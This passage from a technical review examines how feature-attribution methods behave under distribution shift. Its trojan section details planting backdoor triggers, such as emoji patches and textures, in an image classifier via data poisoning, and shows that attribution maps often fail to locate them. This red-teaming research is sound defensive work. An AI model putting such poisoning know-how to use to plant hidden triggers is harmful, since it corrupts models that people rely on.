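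Informativeness may be the wrong standard for SHAP and IG, because they describe a model's output, and a bright watermark can change the output of a network that has never seen one. The drop from 0.90 to 0.87 suggests that it did. Some of the high attribution may therefore correctly describe the network's reaction to the watermark, even though it doesn't show what the network learned. Comparing each attribution with the change in output when the watermark is added would show how much of it describes this reaction. The reaction can't explain all the results, because GradientSHAP's response to the watermark changed direction in the inverted-colour runs, although the network's accuracy hardly changed.

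The study used one standard type of network and the methods' default settings, so the methods might do better with other networks or settings. It also used images, so any effect of visual salience would not carry over to tabular data such as loan applications.

Clark and colleagues distinguish three ways a shift could break the shortcut. The photographer's pictures might disappear from the data, the photographer might start taking pictures of other subjects, or the watermark might change its appearance. They demonstrated damage from the first two and expect it from the third. They also point out that some non-causal relations are stable. If a gene causes both a disease and a visible change in brain scans, for example, a model may safely predict the disease from that change. An attribution score does not show which relations will last, so the user has to judge this from knowledge of how the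 data arise.

### Explanations fitted before a shift

Two studies from 2020 changed the distribution of the data and measured whether explanations stayed faithful to a fixed model. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) begins with an example of two perfectly correlated features. The model uses only x₂, but it is explained by a simple imitation that uses only x₁. The model and the imitation agree on every training case and disagree once the correlation breaks. The two-sensor example has the same problem, but here the disagreement is between a model and its explanation.

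Their method, ROPE, fits a simple model g to imitate the original model f even after the inputs have moved in the least favourable way:

minimise over g: E [ max over δ in Δ of loss(g(x + δ), f(x + δ)) ]

The set Δ limits how far each feature may move and approximately limits how many may move together. If the remaining error is at most ε, an allowed change to one feature changes f and g by amounts that differ by at most 2ε on average.

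Unlike marginal SHAP, ROPE can query the model outside the training range, but the developer has to choose how far outside. To detect the term 5·max(0, x₂ − 1) from the earlier example, she would have to let x₂ move by more than about 1, which is fifty of its training standard deviations.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on records of 31,000 bail defendants, 19,000 school students and 22,000 patients. Each dataset covered two states, districts or counties, and the researchers built the explanations on data from one and applied them to the other. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the explanation predicts the same class as the model, here a five-layer neural network. For LIME and SHAP, they combined the local explanations of a few representative cases into one global explanation.

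| Explanation | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| ROPE, several rule sets | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

In separate simulations, they changed the correlations between features, and ROPE lost less than 10% of its fidelity while LIME and SHAP lost much more. When they changed the means or variances, the gap was smaller. However, the simulation can't have run exactly as described. It was supposed to use up to ten features and give every pair the same correlation, drawn at random between −1 and 1, but the shared correlation of ten features can't be below −1/9.

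SHAP's fidelity fell when old explanations were applied to new cases. Recomputing SHAP on the new cases would again give values that add up to the model's outputs. Still, the experiment shows that a summary of a model made in one state can be a worse guide to the same model in another, which is a problem for prospective use. ROPE reduces the loss of fidelity, but neither ROPE nor its evaluation predicts which features will gain influence.

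Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2020) proposed a different method, PRoFILE, in *Accurate and Robust Feature Importance Estimation under Distribution Shifts*. They train a second network alongside the main one to estimate the main network's error on any input. A feature's importance is how much this estimated error rises when they mask the feature. Computing it requires no labels from the new data.

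The PRoFILE study changed the correlations in simulated data by up to 0.2 and raised the variances by 0.25 to 0.75, then masked the quarter of features each method ranked highest and recorded how much the prediction changed. Masking PRoFILE's top features changed the prediction more than masking those chosen by LIME, SHAP or a related masking method. PRoFILE also did better on corrupted photographs, except for one type of blur where the methods were about equal. The test somewhat favours PRoFILE, which also computes importance by masking. PRoFILE was explaining shifted inputs that had already arrived, so the results are evidence for using it retrospectively. Its error estimates for those inputs are extrapolations, although their average rose steadily as the corruption became more severe.

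### Trojans

The shifts discussed so far change features that the training data already contain. A trojan, or backdoor, is an association that someone deliberately builds into a model between a specific trigger and an output. It has no effect on data without the trigger but can determine the output when the trigger appears, so trojans are the extreme case of influence growth.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted twelve trojans in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The triggers were small patches pasted onto an image, visual styles applied to the whole image, or ordinary objects already in it.

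| Trigger | Example | Images redirected to the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji makes any image a "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | The texture of elephant skin makes any image "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Natural object | A fork makes any image a "cicada" | 31–43% |

The researchers altered only one training image in 3,000 for the patches and styles, and relabelled about one in 1,500 for the natural objects. Accuracy on clean images dropped by 2.9 percentage points. Suppose a trigger is a single feature that raises the probability of its target class from 0 to 1. Its average influence is zero on clean data and about 0.0003 on training data that contains it once in 3,000 images. If half of the new images contain it, its average influence is 0.5, which is 1,500 times as high as on the training data.

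Casper and colleagues argue that attribution is poorly suited to finding such problems. An attribution method describes how a model responds to the features of the inputs it receives, so it cannot reveal a response to a trigger that none of those inputs contain. If the user does have images with the trigger, she doesn't need a heat map, because she can see from the predictions that, for example, the network labels wallets with a green star as orangutans. On this view, attribution can't extend a user's understanding of a model very far beyond the data she already has.

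To test the methods under favourable conditions, they gave 16 of them images that did contain a patch trigger, using a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19. They measured the correlation between each map and the area the patch covered. Most methods struggled to beat a simple edge detector. Scored by average distance from the true area, most methods did beat the edge detector, but all except one, a simple technique that Zeiler and Fergus published in 2013, usually scored worse than a completely blank map. The patch covers only about 8% of the image, so a blank map is correct for the other 92%. A map that highlights a few extra areas could therefore score worse than a blank one and still direct a person's attention to the patch.

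In an earlier example, from *What Do You See?* (2020), a trojaned network misclassified a picture of a harvester because of a yellow square in the corner. People could easily see the square, but the attribution map highlighted the hay instead.

The argument about missing triggers seems right for a feature absent from all the available data, and it matches the query argument for features that stay inside a box of training values. But it is too strong for rare features, because a developer who has the full training data, including the altered images, could find a trigger among the largest individual attributions even though its mean attribution is negligible.

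Some evidence also suggests that attribution can help people look slightly beyond their data. Ziegler and colleagues (2022) showed people which words most affected a text classifier, which helped them rewrite examples to make it fail. But the people started from existing examples and searched nearby, and this took a lot of work. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2024), which uses trojans to compare attribution methods, is more optimistic than Casper and colleagues and offers guidance on using attributions to defend against backdoors. Such a defence could be useful once a triggered input has arrived, for example to locate and remove the trigger, but it would not help a developer who has only clean images.

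Casper and colleagues prefer feature synthesis, which constructs inputs that push the network towards a chosen output. A user might ask for patches that make the network predict "bullfrog" and check whether anything like a smiley emoji appears. The researchers tested seven existing methods and two new ones, and asked people to identify the triggers from the resulting pictures. The synthesis tools performed better than the attribution methods despite having less information, but still left much room for improvement. The best existing method used an image generator to produce patches that still work when their position and appearance change.

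Trojans are artificial defects that networks tend to learn unusually strongly. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, which invited researchers to improve on these results, calls the benchmark a basic sanity check because many real bugs are unlikely to resemble trojans. Failing it is therefore more informative than passing it, since a method that can't locate a patch controlling 95% of predictions probably won't find a subtler dependence either.

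### Attribution inside a language model

Attribution can also score the internal features of a network. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, did this with Pythia-70M, a small language model. Single neurons in such models usually respond to several unrelated things, so they first trained sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

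x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a direction, fᵢ(x) is how strongly it is active, b is a constant vector, and ε(x) is the part the autoencoder does not reproduce. Many directions correspond to something a person can recognize, such as female pronouns.

The importance of a direction is the change in some measure of the output when fᵢ is set to zero. Testing thousands of directions one at a time would be slow, so Marks and colleagues estimate the change with IG, using fᵢ in place of a pixel and zero as the baseline. A simpler estimate from a single gradient worked well for most of the network but underestimated effects in the earliest layers.

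Their procedure for removing spurious features is called SHIFT, short for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming:

1. Train a classifier on the activations of the language model.
2. Use IG to find the internal features with the largest effect on its performance.
3. Have a person inspect these features and mark those that are irrelevant to the task.
4. Set the marked features to zero, and optionally retrain the classifier without them.

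The experiment used short professional biographies. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test data contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the worst group is the one of these four with the lowest accuracy.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
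|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| After SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The original classifier had mostly learned to classify by gender. After SHIFT and retraining, it did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, although SHIFT used no labelled examples that broke the correlation between gender and profession.

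This is a successful prospective use of attribution. The scores came from the biased data, the person acted on them, and the benefit appeared on data with a different distribution. But the success depended on the person's judgement that gender should not affect the answer. Gender also had a large influence on the biased data, so it was bound to rank near the top. SHIFT would have missed a feature whose influence was negligible there and grew later.

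Critics who repeated the experiment argue that the task was too easy to show that internal features are necessary. Marks and colleagues had removed 55 features from various parts of the network. Removing only the ten directly after the embedding layer, where the model has looked up each word but not yet processed the sentence, raised accuracy to 85.6% without retraining, which is 89% of the improvement from removing all 55. Accuracy for the worst group was 72.3%, compared with 76.0% when all 55 were removed. Removing only the other 45 gave 84.0% overall but 58.5% for the worst group.

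Features at that level mostly represent individual words, so the critics instead deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biased biographies. They then trained a new classifier on activations from the model's first layer. Its accuracy was 93.7% overall and 89.2% for the worst group, slightly better than SHIFT with retraining. With activations from the fourth layer, which the original experiment had used, accuracy was 86.5%.

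Deleting words requires knowing that gender is the problem, and SHIFT is meant for cases where nobody knows this beforehand. But ordinary attribution to the input words would probably also have ranked "she" and "he" near the top. The critics don't consider SHIFT a bad method, but they want it tested where the unwanted signal can't be identified from single words. One example is a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training and may prefer flattering answers to correct ones.

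In 2025, Karvonen et al. and Casademunt et al. tested related methods on more complex datasets, with promising results. The methods still had to separate only fairly simple concepts, such as the sentiment of a product review and the type of product.

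## Attributions observed before and after real shifts

When a model is in use, no one knows in advance which feature will cause problems, and labels for new cases may arrive months late or never. But the inputs are available immediately, and SHAP values can be computed from them without labels. Several monitoring methods therefore compare a fixed model's attributions on new data with those on old data.

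### A classifier that compares explanations

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, train a second classifier to tell old attributions from new ones. It works as follows:

1. Compute SHAP values for held-out cases from the old data, and label each set of values 0.
2. Compute SHAP values for the new cases, and label each set 1.
3. Train a classifier, usually a logistic regression, to predict the label from the SHAP values.
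4. Measure its AUC on cases it was not trained on.

The AUC (or AUROC) is 0.5 if the classifier cannot tell old explanations from new ones and 1 if it separates them completely. The logistic regression's coefficients show which features' attributions distinguish the new cases from the old ones.

Average SHAP attributions can reveal a change in correlation that tests of single features miss. Suppose the model is f = x₁x₂, and both features are standard normal and uncorrelated in training. With the training data as background, SHAP gives each feature x₁x₂/2, which averages zero on the training data. If the correlation rises to 0.2 while each feature's own distribution stays the same, the product averages 0.2 and each feature's attribution averages 0.1.

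Mougan and colleagues ran this example with a boosted-tree model and 50,000 cases from each distribution. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distributions of one variable in two samples. The test detected no change in the two inputs (p = 0.33 and 0.60) but did detect a change in the SHAP values of both (p < 10⁻¹⁴⁷).

A monitor using only the model's predictions would also have detected the change, since the average prediction moved from 0 to 0.2. In a similar experiment with a third feature, Mougan and colleagues gradually raised the correlation and checked how closely each monitor's reading followed it. The explanation detector's reading had a correlation of 0.99 with the size of the change, compared with 0.97 for a measure of the distance between the old and new predictions.

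The explanation detector has a clearer advantage when changes in the features cancel out in the prediction. Suppose f = x₁ + x₂, with x₁ spread evenly between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2, and the two features then swap ranges. The distribution of predictions stays the same, but against the training background, the average attribution of x₁ rises from 0 to 1 and that of x₂ falls from 0 to −1. Against a background drawn from the new data, both averages would still be zero and the detector would find nothing.

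Mougan and colleagues also give a linear version of the correlation example, which works only with conditional SHAP recomputed on the new data. For f = x₁ + x₂ with standard normal features and a new correlation ρ, the conditional attribution of x₁ changes from x₁ to x₁ + ρ(x₁ − x₂)/2, while the marginal attribution stays x₁. But conditional SHAP also gives credit to features the model does not use when they are correlated with ones it does. A user therefore has to choose between detecting the change in correlation and another advantage the paper claims, that the detector ignores changes in unused features.

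Detecting the shift also depends on the choice of classifier. In the linear example f = x₁ + 5x₂, the influence of x₂ grows fifty-fold because its values spread out, but its average attribution remains zero. A logistic regression scores cases by a weighted sum of their attributions, and the distribution of every such sum is symmetric around zero in both datasets, so its AUC is 0.5 and it misses the shift. A classifier that can use the size of the attributions regardless of sign, such as boosted trees or a logistic regression that also receives the absolute SHAP values, would reach about 0.99.

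### Census data

Mougan and colleagues ran a test on real data by training income models on white respondents to a US survey, then mixing in growing shares of a group the models had not seen. The detector's AUC rose with that share, with a correlation of 0.98. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the inputs did just as well, at 0.99, so the SHAP values gave no advantage in detecting the new group. Unlike the input test, the detector depends on the model. It was barely sensitive to the shift when the model was a decision tree of depth one or two, and became more sensitive with deeper trees.

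The second experiment used a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The original data came from California in 2014, and the new data came from several states and Puerto Rico in 2018. Explanations for California in 2018 were closest to the original ones, and those for Puerto Rico differed most. To find the features responsible, Mougan and colleagues refitted the detector on 1,000 random resamples and measured how far each coefficient had moved from its usual range in the 2014 data. The coefficient for place of birth moved furthest for Puerto Rico, Kansas, Hawaii and Minnesota. For Texas, working hours and race moved slightly further than place of birth, as did education and race for New York.

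This retrospective evidence is useful because it narrows an investigation from ten features to one or two. It shows that the income model responds to the expected difference in birthplaces between people in Kansas and California, but it does not establish that the model is less accurate in Kansas.

### Changes the detector cannot see

A concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged does not affect a fixed model's SHAP values, so the detector's AUC stays at 0.5 however inaccurate the model has become. Mougan and colleagues state this limit and add that their method cannot predict a loss of performance.

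Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, describe a case where the relation between features and labels appears to have no longer held after a shift. They predicted how strongly each RNA transcript in human cells responded to a gene-silencing experiment. A transcript's abundance had a correlation of −0.468 with the response score on day 2 and −0.001 on day 7. A linear model trained on day 2 explained 36% of the variance in held-out day 2 data, but did worse on day 7 than predicting the average.

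They found the breakdown by correlating features with response scores, which a monitor without labels could not do. The size of the collapse is also doubtful. The score was the day 7 measurement minus the day 2 measurement, and this subtraction by itself tends to produce a negative correlation with day 2 abundance. When Shoeibi and colleagues recomputed the scores from a separate set of transcripts, the linear model explained only 5% of the variance on day 2, so the explained variance had much less room to fall by day 7.

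### A production monitor

Amazon's cloud platform for machine learning, SageMaker, has a simpler check, which AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* documents. It ranks the features by their overall attribution on the training data and again on live data, and compares the two rankings with a score called normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG):

NDCG = [ Σᵢ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1) ] / [ Σᵢ a(fᵢ) / log₂(i + 1) ]

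Here fᵢ is the feature ranked i-th on the training data, f′ᵢ is the feature ranked i-th on the live data, and a is a feature's attribution on the training data. The score is 1 if the ranking has not changed, and it falls most when a feature that was important in training drops in the ranking. SageMaker raises an alert when the score is below 0.90.

AWS's example is a college admissions model. In training, the attributions are 0.70 for the SAT score, 0.50 for school grades and 0.05 for class rank. On live data they are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70, so the order is reversed. The NDCG has a numerator of 0.05/1 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.70/2 = 0.715 and a denominator of 0.70/1 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.05/2 = 1.040. The result is 0.69, and the monitor raises an alert.

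The formula uses live attributions only to put the features in order, so it can miss a large increase in a feature's influence. Suppose instead that the SAT score and grades keep their training attributions while class rank rises from 0.05 to 0.60. Its attribution has grown twelve-fold and now exceeds that of grades, but the NDCG is 0.94 and there is no alert. If it had grown nine-fold, to 0.45, the order would be unchanged and the score would be exactly 1. A developer worried about such increases would do better to track each feature's influence directly, against a fixed background.

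Mougan and colleagues found that the ranking score followed gradual shifts less closely than their own detector did. The ranking score's correlation with the share of the unseen group was 0.81 for boosted trees and 0.37 for logistic regression, while the detector's was 0.98 for both. Some of this gap is expected, because a score based on rankings changes only when two features change places.

The check is part of SageMaker Model Monitor, which AWS closed to new customers on July 30, 2026. Existing customers can still use it, but AWS plans no new features. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* recommends replacing it with a set of open-source tools and dashboards, which it says cover attribution drift. But none of the seven packages it lists has attribution drift as its stated focus. Those for ordinary predictive models concentrate on changes in the data and in prediction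 quality.

### The same change with and without errors

An alert from either monitor means that the model is responding to something new, but not necessarily that its answers are now wrong. In the linear example, the influence of x₂ rises from 0.08 to 3.99, and at least three different events could cause the same rise.

| What happened | Influence of x₂ | Typical error added |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ varies more, and its effect on the label is still 5 per unit | 0.08 → 3.99 | 0 |
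| x₂ varies more, but its effect on the label levels off beyond ±0.1 | 0.08 → 3.99 | 4.6 |
| A faulty instrument multiplies every reading of x₂ by 50 | 0.08 → 3.99 | 4.9 |

The developer could not have foreseen the second case from the training data, where 0.1 is five standard deviations from the mean. The recorded inputs, model outputs and SHAP values have the same distributions in all three cases, so no monitor that uses only these can tell the cases apart. A few labelled examples would separate the first case from the other two, and someone who inspected the instrument could identify the third.

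### When the model changes too

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed model, but many organisations retrain their models on new data. Attributions before and after retraining then differ because both the data and the model have changed.

Suppose the true coefficient of x₂ was 4.5 all along and the original model estimated it as 5, an error too small to notice in training. After x₂ spreads out, the developer retrains and obtains 4.5. Comparing the old model on old data with the new model on new data would show the influence of x₂ rising from 0.08 to 3.59. Running the old model on the new data separates the influence growth, a rise of 3.91 caused by the inputs, from a fall of 0.40 caused by retraining.

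Two studies deal with changes in the model. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (2023) examines whether an explanation that someone could act on, such as one given to a rejected loan applicant, still holds after the lender retrains the model on shifted data. *Delta-Audit* (2025) compares two versions of a model by subtracting one version's attributions from the other's on the same inputs. Because both studies compare different models, neither provides evidence about how a fixed model's reliance on its features will change under shift.

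Comparing attributions between models can also reveal a concept shift. Mougan and colleagues trained one model on labels generated by x₁²x₂ and another on labels generated by x₁x₂², with the same inputs. The inputs, labels and predictions had the same distributions in both cases, but the SHAP values differed. However, training the second model requires new labels, and a developer who has them can measure the old model's error directly. She would also need a control, because retraining alone can change the ranking of correlated features.

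### Concentration as a warning

The closest thing to evidence for prospective use is a case study of the COVID-19 pandemic. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, proposes that a model is fragile if one feature accounts for much of its total SHAP importance. The measure is

C = φ₁ / (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ)

where φ₁ is the largest mean absolute SHAP value among p features. Lee suggests treating a model as vulnerable if C exceeds 40%.

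This failure is specific to conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels instead of a single one. The developer calibrates the sets on past cases so that they contain the true label a chosen share of the time, here 90%. This share, called coverage, is guaranteed only if new cases resemble the calibration cases.

Lee used sales order records for eight tasks, such as predicting an order's payment terms. The training data ended in February 2020, the validation data ran from February to July 2020, and the test data came from after July. For each task, Lee trained 50 models with LightGBM, a program for boosted trees, and computed C on the validation data.

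| Task | C (%) | Coverage lost (points) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 54.2 | 77.1 | +4.0 |
| Shipping condition | 50.7 | 71.6 | +11.9 |
| Shipping point | 48.8 | 18.5 | +13.1 |
| Sales group | 47.3 | 71.2 | +1.0 |
| Sales office | 42.6 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Delivery terms, per item | 28.9 | 11.3 | +63.4 |
| Plant | 23.9 | 10.6 | −8.7 |
| Delivery terms, per order | 23.7 | 8.5 | +7.6 |

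The rank correlation between concentration and lost coverage was 0.83 (p = 0.010). Standard tests for distribution shift detected a shift on all eight tasks, but their readings correlated with lost coverage at 0.19 at most. Concentration was harmless without a large shift. In a comparison limited to 2018 and 2019, the payment-terms models lost no coverage.

The 40% rule flags all three severe failures, but it also flags sales office, where nothing went wrong. Lee attributes this to a stable feature, the sales organisation, and suggests exempting such cases, but only this example supports the exemption. Shipping point is ambiguous because most of its 50 models kept their coverage while a few lost nearly all of it, giving a median loss of 1.2 points and a mean of 18.5. Lee calls the task robust in the main text but counts it as a correct warning when evaluating the threshold.

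Coverage is also an odd measure of failure here, because accuracy rose on all three of the worst tasks. Lee concludes that these models became confidently wrong, but some of the lost coverage may come from correct predictions. In this version of conformal prediction, a label's score is its own probability plus that of every more likely label, and the prediction set includes only labels that score below a calibrated cut-off. If the model gives its first choice a probability above the cut-off, the set is empty and counts as a miss even when that choice is right. This could have happened here, because the models became more confident on exactly these three tasks.

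Lee computed the warning after the shift had begun, using validation data from the first six months of the pandemic, so the concentration scores already reflect altered conditions. These data predate the test data, so the warning is a forecast of how a shift already under way would continue. Lee also took the 40% threshold from a gap in the scores of these same eight tasks.

### The threshold on other datasets

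Lee then applied the threshold unchanged to nine other datasets, and excluded one from the main analysis because it had only three classes. Of the remaining eight, four had no real shift, so a rule that never raised an alarm would also have been right about them. The other four are more informative:

- On forest-cover data, where the test area differed from the training areas, C was 49.8% and coverage fell by 81.8 points. The rule correctly gave a warning.
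- On network-attack data, C was 21.1% and coverage fell by 15.9 points on average, with anything from a slight gain to a loss of 73.5 points in individual runs. The rule gave no warning.
- On gas-sensor data and on movement data from people not seen in training, C was below 20% and coverage held up. The rule was right to stay silent.

On fresh data, the threshold flagged one failure and missed another. Lee's main result is a correlation of 0.85 across 16 tasks, but these include the original eight and the four datasets without a shift. The excluded Stack Overflow dataset had a concentration of 48.9%, and its coverage improved. Including it lowers the correlation to 0.65. Lee describes the threshold as exploratory and calls for a prospective test.

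The result also varied with the type of model. On the original eight tasks, the correlation was 0.67 for CatBoost (another boosted-tree program), 0.55 for XGBoost and 0.30 for random forests. It was 0.43 (p = 0.29) for multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of neural network. The perceptrons lost 78 points of coverage on sales group and 61 on payment terms, although C was only about 28% for both. Lee measured the perceptrons' concentration by shuffling each feature and recording the effect, so their results were not a test of SHAP.

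Lee argues that the warning works for boosted trees because boosting reinforces a model's dependence on a single feature. Eight tasks are too few to support a distinction between boosted trees and other models, since a difference between correlations of 0.83 and 0.43 could easily arise by chance. The XGBoost result is also closer to the perceptrons' than to LightGBM's. Fragility does seem to depend on the trained model and not just on the data. On shipping condition, CatBoost had a concentration of 53.7% and lost 1.1 points of coverage, while LightGBM had a concentration of 50.7% and lost 71.6 points.

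Lee supports the measure with a theorem that assumes the dominant feature is the one that breaks. Under that assumption, a model that depends more on that feature has a worse guarantee. The sales data partly fit, since the models for shipping condition and sales group relied mainly on document numbers, which rarely recur. A developer could have spotted that problem without a concentration score, by asking whether a document number should predict anything.

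Even a reliable concentration score would identify fragile models, not the features whose influence will grow. In the example f = x₁ + 5x₂, C is 91% on the training data, so the rule would give a warning, but x₁ is the dominant feature and x₂ is the one whose influence grows. Lee's plots of importance before and after the shift are similarly mixed. In a task where the model failed, the top feature's importance grew 4.5-fold and it remained the top feature. In a task where the model still performed well, the importance of several features grew ten- to twenty-fold and the ranking changed.

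## Methods that attribute the shift itself

SHAP and IG divide a single output among the features of one input. After a shift, a developer often needs to divide a change between the old data and the new, such as the rise in the model's average error or the change in its average prediction. Comparing SHAP values from before and after the shift, as the explanation-shift detector does, doesn't do this, because a feature's attribution can grow without adding any error. Several methods therefore explain the difference between the two distributions directly, usually by applying Shapley's formula to whatever changed.

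### Switching components from old to new

The "players" in such a calculation are components of the data distribution. The simplest split has two, the distribution of the inputs, p(x), and the relation of labels to inputs, p(y|x). Each component joins the game by switching from its old form to its new one. Let M(S) be the outcome of interest, for instance the average error, when the components in S are new and the rest are old. With two components A and B, the share of A is

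φ_A = ½ [M(A) − M(∅)] + ½ [M(A, B) − M(B)]

The first bracket is the effect of switching A first, and the second is the effect of switching it after B.

Suppose the model is again f = x₁ + 5x₂. The standard deviation of x₂ rises from 0.02 to 1, and at the same time the true coefficient of x₂ falls from 5 to 4. The model's squared error rises by (5 − 4)² times the average of x₂².

| Inputs | Relation to the label | Squared error added |
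|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0 |
| New | Old | 0 |
| Old | New | 0.0004 |
| New | New | 1 |

Neither change does noticeable harm by itself. Switching the inputs first attributes the whole error to the relation, while switching the relation first attributes nearly all of it to the inputs. Averaging the two orders gives each component a share of 0.50.

These shares add up to the total, but they don't measure how much error fixing each change would remove. Undoing either change would remove almost all of the error, twice its share. A developer deciding what to fix therefore needs the four values in the table as well as the two shares.

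Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, used this construction without a predictive model, to answer questions such as why a retailer's average stock had fallen. They split the joint distribution into causal mechanisms, each giving the distribution of one variable given its direct causes. When the change in the joint distribution is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the mechanisms' contributions add up, and the order in which the mechanisms are changed doesn't matter. The order does matter for changes in the distribution or mean of a single variable, so in those cases they average over all orders.

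### Causal mechanisms and lost performance

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to a model's performance. The method needs labelled cases from both distributions, as well as a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly influence which. It also assumes that every variable in the graph has been recorded.

The data alone are not enough to identify which mechanism's shift caused a loss in performance. In one process, the mean of y shifts and x equals y plus noise, as when a disease causes a symptom. In another, the mean of x shifts and y equals x plus noise, as when an exposure causes a disease. A model that predicts y as a multiple of x loses the same amount of performance in both. The correct attribution is to the mechanism for y in the first process and the mechanism for x in the second, and only knowledge of the causal direction can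 distinguish the two cases.

No data exist from distributions that mix old and new mechanisms, so the method simulates them by reweighting old cases. If patients over 63 make up 20% of the old data and 50% of the new, each patient over 63 in the old data counts 2.5 times and every other patient 0.625 times. For more complicated mechanisms, Zhang and colleagues estimate the weights by training classifiers to tell old cases from new ones.

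Reweighting works only if the old data contain cases like the new ones. The table above came from a formula, and reweighting a realistic sample could not have reproduced it. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the largest of 10,000 training values of x₂ would be about 0.08, and no set of weights can give such values a standard deviation of 1. The method therefore can't analyse the shift that causes the fifty-fold growth in influence.

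Estimating the weights also takes a lot of data. In a simulation with two components, the correct shares of the added error were −0.064 for the inputs and 0.169 for the relation. (These figures fit an initial input mean of 1, although the paper gives it as 0.) The inputs' share is negative because they moved closer to zero, where a wrong slope causes less error. With 1,000 samples, the typical error in estimating the relation's share was about 0.18, larger than the share itself. With 50,000 samples, it fell to roughly 0.04.

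In their main case study, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on patients from the American Midwest to predict deaths in intensive care, then evaluated it on patients from the South. They had deliberately removed many older patients from the Midwestern training data. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to the age distribution. This result is less certain than it looks because the method used only 250 patients from the South.

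The result has some independent support. When the researchers added older Midwestern patients and retrained, the performance loss shrank by 36.6%, and the new model did better than one trained on the merged data or on the few Southern patients alone. This confirms that age mattered, but it doesn't test the other 70% of the loss, which the method divided among mechanisms such as the distribution of vital signs given age.

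In a test on artificial face images, the researchers changed between one and six of nine mechanisms, such as how often men in the pictures were bald. They then checked whether the mechanisms with the largest attributions were the ones they had changed. On average, 72% of them were when two mechanisms had changed, and 91% were when six had. Random guessing would get 22% and 67% right, so the 91% is less impressive than it seems. Some misses were unavoidable, because a changed mechanism that doesn't affect the model should receive no attribution.

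Zhang and colleagues also built a baseline from SHAP. It tested which features had shifted, computed their mean absolute SHAP values on the new data, and scaled these to add up to the lost performance. The baseline failed completely when the mechanism that generated the label had changed. It could not have succeeded in that case, because it can attribute the loss only to the model's input features. So the comparison mostly confirms that explaining a model's predictions, as SHAP does, is different from explaining its lost performance.

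The attribution can also be coarse. In a study of tumour detection in tissue images from five hospitals, the method attributed most of the lost accuracy to the images and little to how pathologists labelled them. This agrees with earlier findings that adapting models to unlabelled images helps on this dataset. But the method treated the whole image as a single component, so it could not show whether the staining, the scanner or the tissue was responsible.

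### Matching new inputs to old ones

Labels often arrive late, and few developers have a complete causal graph. Explanatory performance estimation (XPE), the method proposed in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, does without both. Its players are individual features, and it works as follows:

1. Pair new inputs with old ones by optimal transport, usually minimising the total squared distance.
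2. Give each new input the known label of its old partner.
3. For any set K of features, build a mixed input that has the new values for the features in K and the partner's old values for the rest.
4. Compute the model's loss on each mixed input, and apply the Shapley formula to these losses.

In the linear example, the new input (0.5, 1.0) has the old partner (0.5, 0.02). The model outputs 5.5 for the new input and 0.6 for the partner. If the partner's label was 0.6, XPE estimates a squared error of 4.9², or about 24, and attributes all of it to x₂. This is correct if a faulty instrument has multiplied every reading of x₂ by 50. But if x₂ really has begun to vary more and still affects the label by 5 per unit, the true label is 5.5 and the model has made no error.

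XPE therefore depends on the assumption that shifts preserve labels. If the label distributions of true partners differ by at most ε, and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the estimated average loss is provably within 2ε of the real one. The assumption is much more plausible for shifts caused by dirty lenses or broken sensors than for changes in the population. A variant called XPPE avoids estimating labels by explaining the rise in the model's uncertainty, measured by the entropy of its predicted probabilities, but a model can also be confidently wrong.

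To evaluate the method, its developers defined shift-faithfulness. They restore the features in a set K to their original values and record how much the loss falls. They then repeat this for many sets of the same size and compute

S = corr over K [ Σ φⱼ for j in K , loss(new input) − loss(new input with K restored) ]

A score of 1 means the attributions perfectly predict how much performance recovers when someone reverses part of the shift. Computing the score requires the original, unshifted version of every input, which exists only when researchers created the shift themselves.

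XPE was tested on four sets of images: handwritten digits, clothing, medical scans of organs and chest X-rays. Each set was altered with eight corruptions, including fog, changed brightness and zigzag lines. XPE averaged 0.62 over the 32 combinations. It did best on local damage and worst on changes to the whole picture. On chest X-rays, for example, it scored 0.79 for scattered bright and dark pixels but 0.25 for fog.

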